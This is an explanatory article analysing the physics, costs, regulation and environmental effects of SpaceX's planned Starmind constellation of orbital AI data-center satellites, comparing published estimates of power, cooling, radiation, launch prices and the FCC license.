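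SpaceX and Google plan to use a sun-synchronous orbit instead, which passes close to the poles. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the bulge's gravity slowly turns the plane of the orbit. At a height of 500 to 1,000 kilometers and the right tilt, the plane turns exactly once a year, so it keeps the same angle to the sun all year. A satellite that follows the line between day and night then has the sun to one side almost all the time. Nishball and colleagues estimate that it would still be in darkness for up to 35 minutes a day, which leaves an average of about 1.3 kilowatts.

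| Panel's location | Average output of a 1 kW panel | Advantage of the sunny orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent desert site | 0.32 kW | 4 times |
| Good American site | 0.25 kW | 5 times |
| Average solar plant in China | 0.13 kW | 10 times |

SpaceX's figure of "more than five times", in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is therefore accurate for a good American site. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of the economics by the research group Forethought, gives three to five times.

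A solar panel in orbit produces five times the power of one at a good site on the ground, but less energy over its lifetime because it lasts for far fewer years. Forethought estimates that radiation reduces the output of ordinary silicon cells by 8 percent a year, and the satellite burns up after about five years. In that time, a 1-kilowatt panel yields about 5.3 kilowatt-years of energy, compared with about 7 over thirty years for the same panel at a good site on the ground.

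The main advantage of orbit is steady power without large batteries. Forethought estimates that supplying 1 kilowatt around the clock on the ground requires $5,590 of solar panels, batteries and backup gas turbines. In orbit it requires about $1,200 of panels weighing 17.6 kilograms, so the two cost the same if launch costs $250 per kilogram. But this comparison counts the full price of the ground equipment in the first five years. If that equipment lasts 20 years and its owner pays 10 percent interest, five years of use costs about $2,600. Launch would then have to cost about $80 per kilogram for orbit to match the ground cost.

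AI1's panels produce 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square meter, according to Quartz (2026), so they cover 600 square meters. They would turn 18 percent of the sunlight into electricity, which is believable for silicon. But if the panels lose 8 percent of their output a year, they will produce less than AI1's average computing load of 120 kilowatts within three years. SpaceX may have allowed for aging in the 150-kilowatt rating, or it may expect the satellite to need less power as chips fail.

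### Shedding heat in a vacuum

Cooling is not easy in space just because space is cold. On Earth, air and water carry heat away from the chips. A vacuum has neither, which is why a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot. The only lasting way for a satellite to lose heat is to radiate it as infrared light from large panels called radiators. The amount follows a simple law:

power = emissivity × 5.67×10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴

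Power is in watts, area in square meters and temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates heat, on a scale from 0 to 1, and white radiator paint reaches about 0.9. Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, a radiator at 67 °C sheds about 80 percent more heat than one at 20 °C.

Tom's Hardware and BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* both report that AI1 has up to 110 square meters of radiators. The specifications on SpaceX's web page for the project, *STARMIND*, list the satellite's dimensions, computing power and power per ton, but not its radiator area. The law can be used to check whether the reported figure is plausible.

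If 110 square meters is the area of the radiator panels, their two faces give 220 square meters of radiating surface. To shed 150 kilowatts, that surface must be at about 340 K, or 67 °C. The radiators also absorb infrared from the Earth, which gives off about 230 watts per square meter. Even with its edge to the sun, a radiator might receive a quarter of that on each face. This would add 11 to 12 kilowatts and raise the temperature to 73 °C.

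| Heat from the satellite | Radiating surface | Temperature needed | With heat from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kW, peak | 220 m² | 67 °C | 73 °C |
| 120 kW, average | 220 m² | 48 °C | 56 °C |
| 120 kW, if 110 m² already counts both faces | 110 m² | 109 °C | 114 °C |

The last row would be too hot for the chips, so the reported figure must be the size of the panels. Forethought says modern chips slow down at about 83 to 85 °C and need coolant no warmer than 40 to 60 °C. AI1 could therefore run at its average load, but 73 °C at peak looks too warm except in short bursts. Musk has said AI chips can operate at 97 °C, which would allow warmer coolant. Otherwise, SpaceX could enlarge the radiators to about 160 square meters, which would keep them at 45 °C even at peak.

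Critics often point to the International Space Station, whose radiators shed only 70 kilowatts. Nishball and colleagues give the radiators' area as 325 square meters and their cost as $340 million to $500 million. Tom's Hardware, citing SemiAnalysis, gives an area of 422 square meters, which doesn't match the firm's own article. With either area, AI1 would have to shed at least six times as much heat per square meter as the station. It can do so mainly because its radiators run much hotter than the station's, where the ammonia coolant leaves at about −40 °C.

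Musk told SpaceNews that it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space", and pointed to more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. That experience is relevant, but Google estimates that a current Starlink has only about 28 kilowatts of solar panels, less than a fifth of AI1's power. SpaceX also claims that its satellites cut the power overhead of cooling by a factor of ten, which is plausible because they need pumps but no chillers or fans. However, the radiators add mass that SpaceX has to pay to launch.

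Specialists disagree about how serious the cooling problem is. The consultancy BCG names cooling and repairs in orbit as the main bottlenecks. Forethought expects radiators to account for only 2 to 5 percent of total cost, less than cooling costs on Earth, but this estimate depends on lightweight radiators that nobody has yet flown at the necessary scale. With the station's 1990s radiator design, cooling would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, compared with about $3 billion on Earth.

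### Radiation

Radiation damages chips gradually by building up electric charge inside them. A single particle can also flip a bit, changing a 0 to a 1 in the middle of a calculation. Satellite makers have usually bought chips hardened against radiation, but according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026), these cost more and lag several generations behind, so they are no use for competitive AI.

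Google tested how an ordinary chip withstands radiation for Project Suncatcher, its plan for AI satellites. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company put one of its Trillium TPUs and the chip's server in a proton beam. The paper estimates that a chip behind 10 millimeters of aluminum would absorb about 150 rads (a unit of radiation dose) a year, or 750 over five years. The chip's high-bandwidth memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, but accumulated radiation caused no permanent failure up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested. These results leave a comfortable margin over the five-year dose, although only one chip received the highest dose. The dose also depends on the orbit, and is roughly ten times as high at 800 kilometers.

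Bit flips are a more serious concern. The TPU produced a wrong result without reporting an error about once every 17 rads, which works out to about nine times a year in orbit. A chip that handles one request a second would get roughly one in three million wrong, and few users would notice. But a training run on 100,000 such chips would have about 100 such errors an hour. Because the chips constantly combine their results, a wrong number on one can spread to the others. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs further study.

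The memory also had errors that the system detected but couldn't correct, about once every 44 rads, or three times a year. Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 such errors a year for an Nvidia chip, which looks too low compared with Google's measurement. Software can usually recover by reloading the model or restarting from a saved copy, so these errors cause delays rather than loss of hardware.

### Failures that nobody can repair

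Chips also break for ordinary reasons. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100 chips had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. A technician can replace a broken part on Earth, but a chip that fails in orbit stays broken, and the solar panels and radiators that served it are wasted.

Forethought assumes that a satellite loses 9 percent of its working chips each year, which adds up to 38 percent after five years. Nishball and colleagues say that 3 to 6 percent of chips a year need human intervention. Without repairs, 14 to 27 percent would have failed after five years. To cover the losses, Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips. That's probably too much, because the chips fail gradually, so on average only about 20 percent would be out of service over the five years. Nobody knows the true failure rate in orbit. Satellites avoid dust and humidity, but they have to survive launch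 and more radiation.

Musk wrote in February that AI satellites would have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs" (quoted by van Berkel). The satellites would still need controllers on the ground, and without maintenance their owner would have to buy spare chips in advance, which adds to the cost. Nishball and colleagues allow for 20 percent spares in orbit, compared with up to 5 percent on Earth.

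### Training a model and answering users

The racks of chips have to exchange results after each training step, which takes a very fast network. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks in a building with 8,000 satellites, roughly 1 GW of computing in either case. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns), each step sends about 12 terabytes of data from one half of the machine to the other.

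A building's network can carry 28,800 terabytes a second between the halves, while satellites flying in a cube-shaped formation, with laser links as fast as Starlink's, could carry 10 terabytes a second. Over those links, the exchange would take 1.2 seconds and the computing for the same step about 3 milliseconds, so the chips would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

That result depends heavily on how often the racks exchange data. Van Berkel assumes an exchange after every million tokens (pieces of words). Meta used up to 16 million tokens per exchange when it trained its largest Llama 3 model. That would raise the computing time per step to about 50 milliseconds without lengthening the exchange, but the chips would still be idle most of the time unless the links also became much faster.

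Google proposes laser links between satellites that carry 10 terabits a second, 100 times as fast as Starlink's. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so the receiver gets much more light if the satellites fly close together. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a cluster of 81 satellites within a kilometer of its center, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. They calculate that the satellites could hold the formation with little extra fuel. In a laboratory, they sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction across a short gap. At 10 terabits a second, the exchange in van Berkel's example would take 12 milliseconds, less than the computing time for a batch the size of Llama's.

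Training in orbit is therefore theoretically possible, but thousands of satellites would have to hold tens of thousands of laser beams on target, and the network would have to keep working when one of them failed. Van Berkel calls faster links a potential game changer, but he thinks even ten years is optimistic for cost-effective training of the largest models in orbit.

Running a trained model for users is much easier. A modern rack has enough memory for a trillion-parameter model, so each satellite can answer requests by itself. A satellite passes over a given ground station for only 5 to 7 minutes at a time, so other satellites have to relay its answers for the rest of the orbit. Nishball and colleagues estimate that relaying can add 30 to 80 milliseconds each way, which hardly matters when an answer takes several seconds.

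The large clusters that Musk expects to run short of power are the hardest kind of data center to move into orbit. Satellites could still help indirectly by running AI models for users, which would free electricity on the ground for training.

### What Starcloud's satellite did

The startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 in 2025. *Space-CIM* (2026), a paper on chips for spacecraft, reports that it was the first H100 used in space and that researchers trained nanoGPT, a very small language model, on it. The test showed that a standard AI chip can survive launch and do useful work in orbit.

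Starcloud-1 revealed little about a full-sized data center, because its single H100 chip draws at most 700 watts and needs no network. The satellite also weighed about 86 kilograms per kilowatt of chip power, compared with SpaceX's figure of 14 for AI1. A group of 12 Chinese satellites, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, has since run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit.

Starcloud eventually wants to attach modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central spine. Cables could then replace the laser links, making training much easier. But nobody has assembled anything like this in space, and Forethought considers the company's published cost estimates too optimistic.

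### The price of reaching orbit

Musk said at Davos that Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, would bring the cost of reaching orbit under $100 a pound, or $220 per kilogram. Prices are much higher now. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* gives Falcon 9's list price as about $74 million. That is $3,200 per kilogram even for a customer who uses the rocket's full 23-ton capacity. Nishball and colleagues put the cost at $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram, and Forethought puts it at about $1,500. These lower figures may be closer to what SpaceX itself spends.

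Musk also promised a hundredfold reduction, but a hundredth of $3,200 is $32, far below the $220 he gave. The difference may come from the baseline. In the prospectus, SpaceX measures its target of a 99 percent cut against a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, which gives $185, or $84 a pound. Compared with Falcon 9, Musk is promising a 7- to 15-fold improvement.

SpaceX might not need a fully reusable Starship to make launches cheap enough for orbital data centers. Forethought estimates a launch cost of $228 per kilogram if SpaceX flies each booster ten times but loses the upper stage on every flight. Reusing both stages ten times would lower the cost to $93 per kilogram. These are estimates of SpaceX's own costs, and outside customers would pay more.

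Google arrived at a similar threshold of $200 per kilogram. At that price, launching a current Starlink satellite would cost about $810 a year per kilowatt of solar power, spread over a five-year life. American data centers pay $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt for electricity. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect SpaceX's price to fall 20 percent each time the total mass it has launched doubles. The price would then reach $200 per kilogram around 2035 if Starship flies about 180 times a year. Their comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, so orbital data centers would need more than cheap launch to compete.

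### What a kilowatt costs

Nishball and colleagues priced a cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 chips, drawing 30.5 kilowatts, both in orbit and on the ground. The table shows their 2026 figures as upfront cost per kilowatt.

| | In orbit | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Launch | $52,000 | None |
| Satellite, or building with power and cooling | $49,000 | $12,500 |
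| Life of the satellite or building | 5 years | 15 years |

A chip costs $8.64 an hour in orbit and $2.37 on the ground, including operating costs and interest. Spares and time lost to radiation raise those costs to $10.91 and $2.49, a ratio of 4.4. Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* reports costs excluding chips of $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, a similar ratio.

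Launch is the largest cost, but cutting it to Musk's $220 per kilogram would only reduce the ratio to about 3. Even free launch would not make this satellite competitive, because the satellite itself would still cost four times as much as a share of a building and last a third as long.

Forethought is much more optimistic. The table shows its cost estimates for five years of computing, each including $25,600 for the chips and other computing hardware.

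| Where the chips run | Five-year cost per kW |
|---|---|
| Earth, solar with gas backup | $36,800 |
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37,600 |
| Earth, solar and batteries without the grid | $42,500 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48,200 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35,000 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30,300 |

By these figures, at roughly the launch price Musk named, orbit would still cost more than any of the Earth sites. It becomes competitive at about $100 per kilogram, but only if engineers also make the servers lighter. In its May 2026 study, Forethought thinks this could happen between 2029 and 2031 if Starship stays on schedule. Nishball and colleagues expect orbit and Earth to cost the same around 2040, although orbit might be only 30 percent more expensive by the early 2030s.

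The two forecasts differ mainly over the cost of the satellite. Forethought's figures imply a cost of roughly $5,000 per kilowatt for everything except chips and launch, about a tenth of SemiAnalysis's $49,000 for 2026. SemiAnalysis is pricing a few small satellites, while Forethought assumes mass production with cheap silicon solar cells. SpaceX builds Starlinks by the thousand, so costs should fall well below the SemiAnalysis figure. But no company has mass-produced satellites that handle this much heat and power.

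The result therefore depends mainly on launch price today. If that price falls to a few hundred dollars per kilogram, the cost of building and replacing the satellites will matter more.

### How light the satellite can be

Launch cost is mass times launch price per kilogram, so mass affects the result almost as much as price does. SpaceX says AI1 provides 70 kilowatts per ton, or about 14 kilograms per kilowatt. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of spacecraft engineering and costs, uses a figure of about 40. At $220 per kilogram, launch would cost $3,100 per kilowatt for AI1 and $8,800 for the heavier satellite. Forethought estimates that everything a ground site needs besides chips costs about $12,000 per kilowatt over five years. If the heavier satellite had to match that cost, little money would be left after launch to build it.

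SpaceX's figure looks ambitious. If it refers to peak power, AI1 weighs about 2.1 tons. Using Forethought's weights for solar panels and radiators, 600 square meters of panels would weigh 0.7 to 1.3 tons and the radiators another 0.3 to 0.4. That leaves between 0.4 and 1.2 tons for the chips, frame, batteries, thrusters and lasers. BGR reports that Musk compared the computing payload to one of Nvidia's GB300 racks, which weighs about 1.4 tons on Earth. SpaceX would have to remove much of the rack's metal frame and other heavy parts.

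Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, has criticized the industry for relying on this kind of rough calculation. He argues that the calculations look promising, but physical limits will keep companies from using all the sunlight and computing power they count on (Tomaswick, 2026, *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*). *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes his further papers on launch, replacement costs and competition with Earth.

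*Orbital Data Centers* similarly concludes that data-center satellites are technically feasible, but can compete for ordinary computing only if they are light, long-lived and almost always busy, and if launch, construction and links to the ground are all very cheap. The case is better for data that satellites collect themselves, such as images of the Earth, because processing it in orbit reduces how much they have to send down.

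Engineers may still find ways to save mass. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across panels that also collect sunlight and shed heat. The heat would then travel only a short distance, and the chips, half a meter apart, could communicate over copper wires. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect designs to move in this direction eventually.

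### Replacing the satellites

The owner of a data center on Earth can replace old chips and keep the building, power supply and cooling, but in orbit the owner has to replace the whole satellite. Varma argues in *Musk’s Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore’s Law Stays Slow* that the pace of chip improvement therefore matters more than cooling or launch. If new chips do far more work per watt within two or three years, a satellite built to last five will be out of date for half its life. Slower progress would let its owner spread the launch cost over more useful years.

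This disadvantage is real but easy to overstate. Data center owners on Earth also keep old chips, which can still earn respectable rents, as Nvidia's 2020 model did. An orbital operator also pays no electricity bill for running an inefficient chip. Very cheap launches would make early replacement more affordable.

When satellites are replaced, the old ones burn up in the atmosphere and leave particles of aluminum oxide, an effect that none of these estimates includes. Van Berkel cites a simulation by scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in which 10,000 tons of reentering satellites a year changed temperatures in parts of the upper atmosphere by 1.5 °C. A fleet of only 3.5 GW would reach that tonnage if its satellites had AI1's power per ton and lasted five years.

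### Paying more to avoid the wait

Supporters of orbital computing reply that companies short of electricity on Earth may pay extra for chips in orbit that run on their own solar panels. Nishball and colleagues model this as an "Elon Musk" scenario, in which construction on the ground peaks in 2028, then stays low for decades. In this scenario, the cost of computing in orbit comes close to the cost on Earth by the early 2030s.

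They don't expect that to happen. In June they wrote that there would be enough data center capacity in 2027 for all the chips the industry could make, which contradicts the 15 GW shortfall Musk cited two months later. They estimate that capacity outside China could grow from 89 GW in 2026 to as much as 338 GW in 2030, though this counts some sources that developers have not yet identified.

Faster options on the ground are also much cheaper than a satellite. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a site with its own generators costs $15,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt before chips, compared with about $100,000 for orbit in 2026. A developer in a hurry would turn first to gas turbines, fuel cells or foreign sites, as Musk's own company did in Memphis.

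Orbital data centers would become attractive if governments blocked most new construction on the ground, or if AI grew so large that turbines and transformers became extremely expensive. Even then, they would not relieve a chip shortage, because they need the same processors and memory as data centers on Earth.

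## SpaceX's plan for a million AI satellites

Eight days after Musk spoke in Davos, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellite radios, for permission to launch up to one million AI satellites. It later named the planned constellation Starmind. The FCC granted the license on 25 November 2026. By early December, SpaceX also had a satellite design, a computer it had developed with Nvidia, and $75 billion from new shareholders. But it had not launched an AI satellite, and Starship, the rocket the plan depends on, was nowhere near flying often enough to launch many of them.

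### From Davos to the share sale

SpaceX filed the application on 30 January, but its FCC file number contains the date 8 January, two weeks before the interview. SpaceX was therefore probably already preparing the application when Musk told Fink that it would launch solar-powered AI satellites within a few years. In its public notice, the FCC (2026) quotes SpaceX as calling the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the power of its star. Musk made the same long-run argument at Davos in different words.

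On 2 February, three days after its satellite application, SpaceX acquired xAI, which Musk also controlled. According to SpaceX's share-sale prospectus, its satellite internet business, Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while the AI business, which includes the social network X, lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. Orbital data centers gave the two companies a reason to merge, since SpaceX could launch satellites and xAI needed computing power.

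SpaceX presented its first AI satellite, AI1, in June and went public the same month. Its initial public offering was the largest ever, and its pitch to investors included orbital data centers, as Riley (2026) reports in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*.

### AI1 and the computer inside it

AI1 supplies its chips with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. SpaceX plans to build it around a version of Nvidia's 72-chip Vera Rubin rack. On 1 December, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform for orbit that SpaceX says the two companies designed together. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that the platform will go into the Starmind satellites and perhaps into other companies' AI spacecraft.

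The prospectus calls SpaceX "the only company capable of building orbital AI compute at scale". If Nvidia does sell Kyber Galaxy to others, SpaceX's competitors won't have to develop their own computers. SpaceX's lead would then come from its rockets and its experience of mass-producing satellites.

The power budget looks tight for 72 of Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin. Each chip would get about 1.7 kilowatts, which would also have to power its share of the processors and network switches. The older chip in Nvidia's GB300 is rated at 1.4 kilowatts by itself, and Rubin draws more. SpaceX will probably have to run the chips below full speed or use fewer of them.

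A million satellites with 72 chips each would need 72 million chips. The industry's output in 2026 was equivalent to about ten million Blackwells, so making Starmind's chips would take about seven years at that rate. If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX would then need more than 14 million chips a year for replacements. This need is one reason SpaceX wants its own chip factory. It is also why the prospectus names chip manufacturing as one of three key constraints on AI growth, alongside data center infrastructure and power generation, whereas Musk singled out electricity in Davos.

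### How much power a million satellites would supply

At an average of 120 kilowatts each, about 8,300 AI1 satellites would supply 1 GW of computing power, and a million would supply 120 GW. Press reports sometimes give 150 GW because they use the peak of 150 kilowatts per satellite instead. The average is the better guide to how much work the constellation could do and how it compares with a data center that runs all day.

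Power figures for orbit and the ground are also not quite comparable, because the 120 kilowatts covers only the computers, while figures for ground sites usually include cooling and spare generators. At Musk's ratio of three kilowatts per chip, 72 million chips on Earth would need about 216 GW.

SpaceX's prospectus describes a long-term goal of launching 100 GW of computing power every year. That would take 833,000 AI1 satellites a year, so SpaceX would reach the license's limit of a million in about 14 months. It would need either much more powerful satellites or a second license.

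### Launches per gigawatt

SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton at peak power implies that AI1 weighs about 2.1 tons. At that weight, 1 GW of the satellites would weigh about 17,900 tons. The current version of Starship, V3, is designed to carry 100 tons to orbit when SpaceX reuses both stages. It could lift about 46 satellites at a time, so 1 GW would take about 180 launches.

| Satellite | Payload per launch | Mass of 1 GW | Launches per GW |
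|---|---|---|---|
| AI1 | 100 tons | 17,900 tons | 179 |
| AI1 | 75 tons | 17,900 tons | 238 |
| Heavier design, 40 kg per kW | 100 tons | 40,000 tons | 400 |
| SpaceX's goal, 100 kW per ton | 100 tons | 10,000 tons | 100 |
| SpaceX's goal, 100 kW per ton | 200 tons | 10,000 tons | 50 |

The second row uses a rough guess of 75 tons per launch, because Starship can carry less to a sun-synchronous orbit. That orbit is nearly polar, so the rocket doesn't get the push from the Earth's rotation that it would get if launched toward the east. The last row uses the 200 tons that SpaceX hopes later versions of Starship will carry. If AI1's 70 kilowatts per ton refers to average power, the satellite weighs 1.7 tons and the first figure drops to about 143 launches.

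These calculations account only for weight. Each AI1's radiators and 600 square meters of solar panels also have to fold into a small space. SpaceX expects Starship to carry up to 60 of its next Starlink satellites at once, so 46 AI1s may well fit, but the company hasn't shown that they do.

SpaceX launched 2,213 tons on 170 rockets in 2025. One gigawatt of AI1s weighs eight times as much, and more than twice as much as everything the company had put in orbit from its founding to March 2026. The goal of 100 GW a year would require launching about a million tons annually. According to the prospectus, this would take "thousands of launches per year". At 100 tons per launch, it would take 10,000 a year, or about 27 a day.

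A failed launch of 46 satellites would also lose about $180 million of computing equipment, based on Nishball and colleagues' estimate of $32,000 per kilowatt for chips, servers and network. SpaceX says it does not typically insure its satellites or rockets.

### Starship's record on reuse

SpaceX reuses the Falcon 9's booster, the large first stage that lifts the rocket off the ground. By March 2026 it had reflown one booster 34 times. But it throws away the upper stage on every flight, which is one reason launches still cost so much. It designed Starship so that both stages would return to the launch tower, where a pair of mechanical arms would catch them.

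SpaceX first caught a Starship booster in October 2024. It reused two boosters in 2025, losing the first during landing and bringing the second down in the sea as planned. The upper stage is harder to recover because it returns at close to orbital speed and needs a heat shield that survives repeated flights.

V3 first flew in May 2026, in Starship's twelfth test overall. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, classed the flight as a mishap and required an investigation. In November, SpaceX caught the upper stage but did not recover the booster. The catch was a major advance because heat shields had been the biggest doubt about reusing the upper stage. However, the booster is the more expensive stage, with 33 engines compared with the upper stage's six.

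Musk said at Davos that Starship would "hopefully" become fully reusable in 2026. To do that, SpaceX had to recover both stages from the same flight and fly them again without rebuilding them, and it had only a few weeks left in 2026 after the November flight. Catching a stage doesn't show how much repair it needs. NASA's Space Shuttle flew repeatedly, but its launches stayed expensive because technicians spent months working on it between flights.

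The price of launch depends on whether Starship becomes fully reusable. SpaceX says in its prospectus that "AI compute satellites at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling." Without it, SpaceX expects to launch some early AI satellites, but more slowly and at higher cost.

Regulation also limits how often Starship can fly. According to the June filing, FAA rules required a waiver for Starship to return from orbit to its launch site, because it passes over populated land on the way. A waiver for an occasional test is much easier to justify than permission for several landings a day.

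### What the license allows

The FCC has authority over Starmind only because the satellites have radios. Most of their data will travel by laser to other satellites, including Starlinks, and the license covers a backup radio system for emergency commands and tracking. Staff at the FCC's Space Bureau issued the order under authority the commissioners had delegated to them.

SpaceX had asked for orbits up to 2,000 kilometers high. The order allows six shells, or bands of altitude, between 500 and 1,002 kilometers. Riley reports that the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for preventing space debris only for orbits below 600 kilometers, and four of the six shells are higher than that. SpaceX must submit a final debris plan and have the license modified before it can use those four.

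Altitude affects how long a dead satellite stays in orbit. At 500 kilometers, drag from traces of air pulls it down within a few years, but at 1,000 kilometers it can stay up for centuries. SpaceX also asked to move some of the higher satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or the sun when they wear out, rather than bring them down within five years. The FCC postponed a decision on that request because SpaceX had not given it enough information.

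*FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the deployment deadlines. The table adds the computing power that meeting each deadline would provide if every satellite were an AI1.

| Deadline | Satellites required | Average computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 120 kW |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW |
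| 25 November 2040 | 1 million | 120 GW |

The FCC sets such deadlines to stop companies from reserving radio frequencies they don't use. SpaceX can meet the first with a single satellite, but the later ones are harder. If it did only the minimum, it would have to launch half a million satellites between 2038 and 2040, or about 15 Starship flights a day, not counting replacements for worn-out satellites. Riley says that missing any deadline would void the license. But the FCC can waive its deadlines, and it would be under pressure to do so if hundreds of thousands of satellites were already in use.

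The license removes a legal obstacle, but it is weak evidence that SpaceX will build the constellation, because the FCC did not have to decide whether the plan makes commercial sense. Amazon, which has a competing satellite internet business, had told the FCC that the application was "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan".

### Collisions

The application drew more than 1,500 public comments, and many of the objections concerned collisions. SpaceX had about 9,600 Starlinks in orbit in March 2026, around three-quarters of all active satellites that can maneuver. In 2025 they made more than 1,000 moves a day to avoid other objects, or one per satellite every nine or ten days. A million satellites maneuvering as often would make more than 100,000 moves a day. The rate could rise as orbits become more crowded, although SpaceX can reduce it by keeping its own satellites in fixed, evenly spaced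 lanes.

Failed satellites would be a bigger problem than traffic, because they can't move out of the way. If 1 percent of a million satellites failed in orbit, 10,000 would be uncontrolled, more than the whole Starlink fleet of March 2026.

Other companies also want the orbits that are best for solar power. The Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the safe use of space, lists nine companies planning orbital data centers. Blue Origin, the rocket company of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, has applied for up to 51,600 satellites. A satellite can follow the line between day and night in either direction, heading north on the morning side of the Earth or on the evening side. If two companies chose opposite directions at the same height, their satellites would meet almost head-on at about 15 kilometers per second. Some governments already use these orbits. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind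 data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian satellites.

The FCC partly accepted the objectors' case on collisions, refusing to approve the higher shells until it sees a better debris plan. But it also found that its rules don't limit the number of satellites in a constellation. It was assessing an unprecedented number of satellites under rules written for much smaller fleets.

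SpaceX takes the danger more seriously in its prospectus than it did in answering critics. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed in March, dismissed environmental and sustainability concerns as "baseless fearmongering", as quoted in a reply by the Center for Space Environmentalism (2026). By June, the company was warning investors that a cyberattack on its satellites could set off a chain of collisions that would make its orbits unusable for an extended period.

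### Astronomy and the atmosphere

Astronomers object that the satellites would be bright. In a dawn-dusk orbit, a satellite passes overhead around sunrise and sunset and is in sunlight almost all the time, so it can shine against a dark sky. AI1's radiators, at 50 to 75 °C, would also glow in infrared, most strongly at wavelengths of about 8 to 9 micrometers. Air is fairly transparent to part of that range, which telescopes on the ground use to study cool objects such as the dust around young stars.

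The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject the application and said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. The FCC answered that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction, and that infrared brightness has nothing to do with a radio license. That may be legally correct, but the society argues that the FCC should consider these effects because no other agency licenses satellites with them in mind. The same problem came up in July, when the FCC approved a test satellite with a large mirror to reflect sunlight onto Earth at night. Randolph (2026) concluded in *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers* that the ruling left nobody responsible for regulating light pollution from satellites.

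The Secure World Foundation also wanted a review of how launches and reentries affect the atmosphere. If each satellite lasts five years, about 200,000 of the million would burn up each year, or nearly 550 a day. Each year's burned-up satellites would weigh around 430,000 tons, some 40 times the amount in the American simulation that found temperature changes in the upper atmosphere. Nobody knows whether the effects would grow in proportion, which is a good reason to study them before the constellation gets that big. According to a Washington Post report summarized in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026), the environmental law group Earthjustice accused the FCC of failing to consider such effects.

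These objections are weak against the first few thousand satellites, which would be a modest addition to Starlink, but much stronger at the scale Musk needs for orbital computing to matter to the AI industry. At 8,300 satellites per gigawatt, a constellation nearly as large as Starlink would have only about as much computing power as one large data center campus on the ground.

### What SpaceX told its investors

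Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) was the first to report the warnings, in April, from an early version of the filing, and noted that they were far more cautious than Musk's public statements. Like Nvidia's warning about power, they are partly meant to protect the company from lawsuits, but several passages in the June version are specific enough to be informative.

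Musk predicted that orbit would become the cheapest place for AI within two to three years. SpaceX's prospectus gives no date. It says only that the company's orbital data centers "can eventually achieve a lower cost than terrestrial data centers over time", and adds that the timetable for reaching 100 GW a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

SpaceX also admits that it can't easily repair or upgrade the satellites and that they will wear out before the computers inside them do. SpaceX goes too far when it warns in the filing that nobody has operated, or even tried to operate, AI computing in orbit. Starcloud had run an Nvidia H100 there the year before, though SpaceX may have meant large-scale computing.

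SpaceX makes a case for the plan in its prospectus. It builds satellites in large numbers, already links them with lasers, and can use Starlink to carry answers to users anywhere. It would test chips on the ground to weed out those that fail early, and move work to other satellites when one breaks. These are advantages over a startup, but they do less to close the gap with a data center on Earth, which needs neither rockets nor satellites.

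### Why Musk had a reason to promote the idea

The share sale gave Musk a strong financial interest in persuading people that AI belongs in space. He was SpaceX's controlling shareholder, and the company's value depended on what investors thought it could become. The prospectus estimates its potential market at $28.5 trillion, of which AI makes up $26.5 trillion and space only $370 billion. Investors who saw SpaceX as mainly a rocket and internet company would have had little reason to include most of that market when valuing it. Orbital data centers would make its rockets an advantage in AI.

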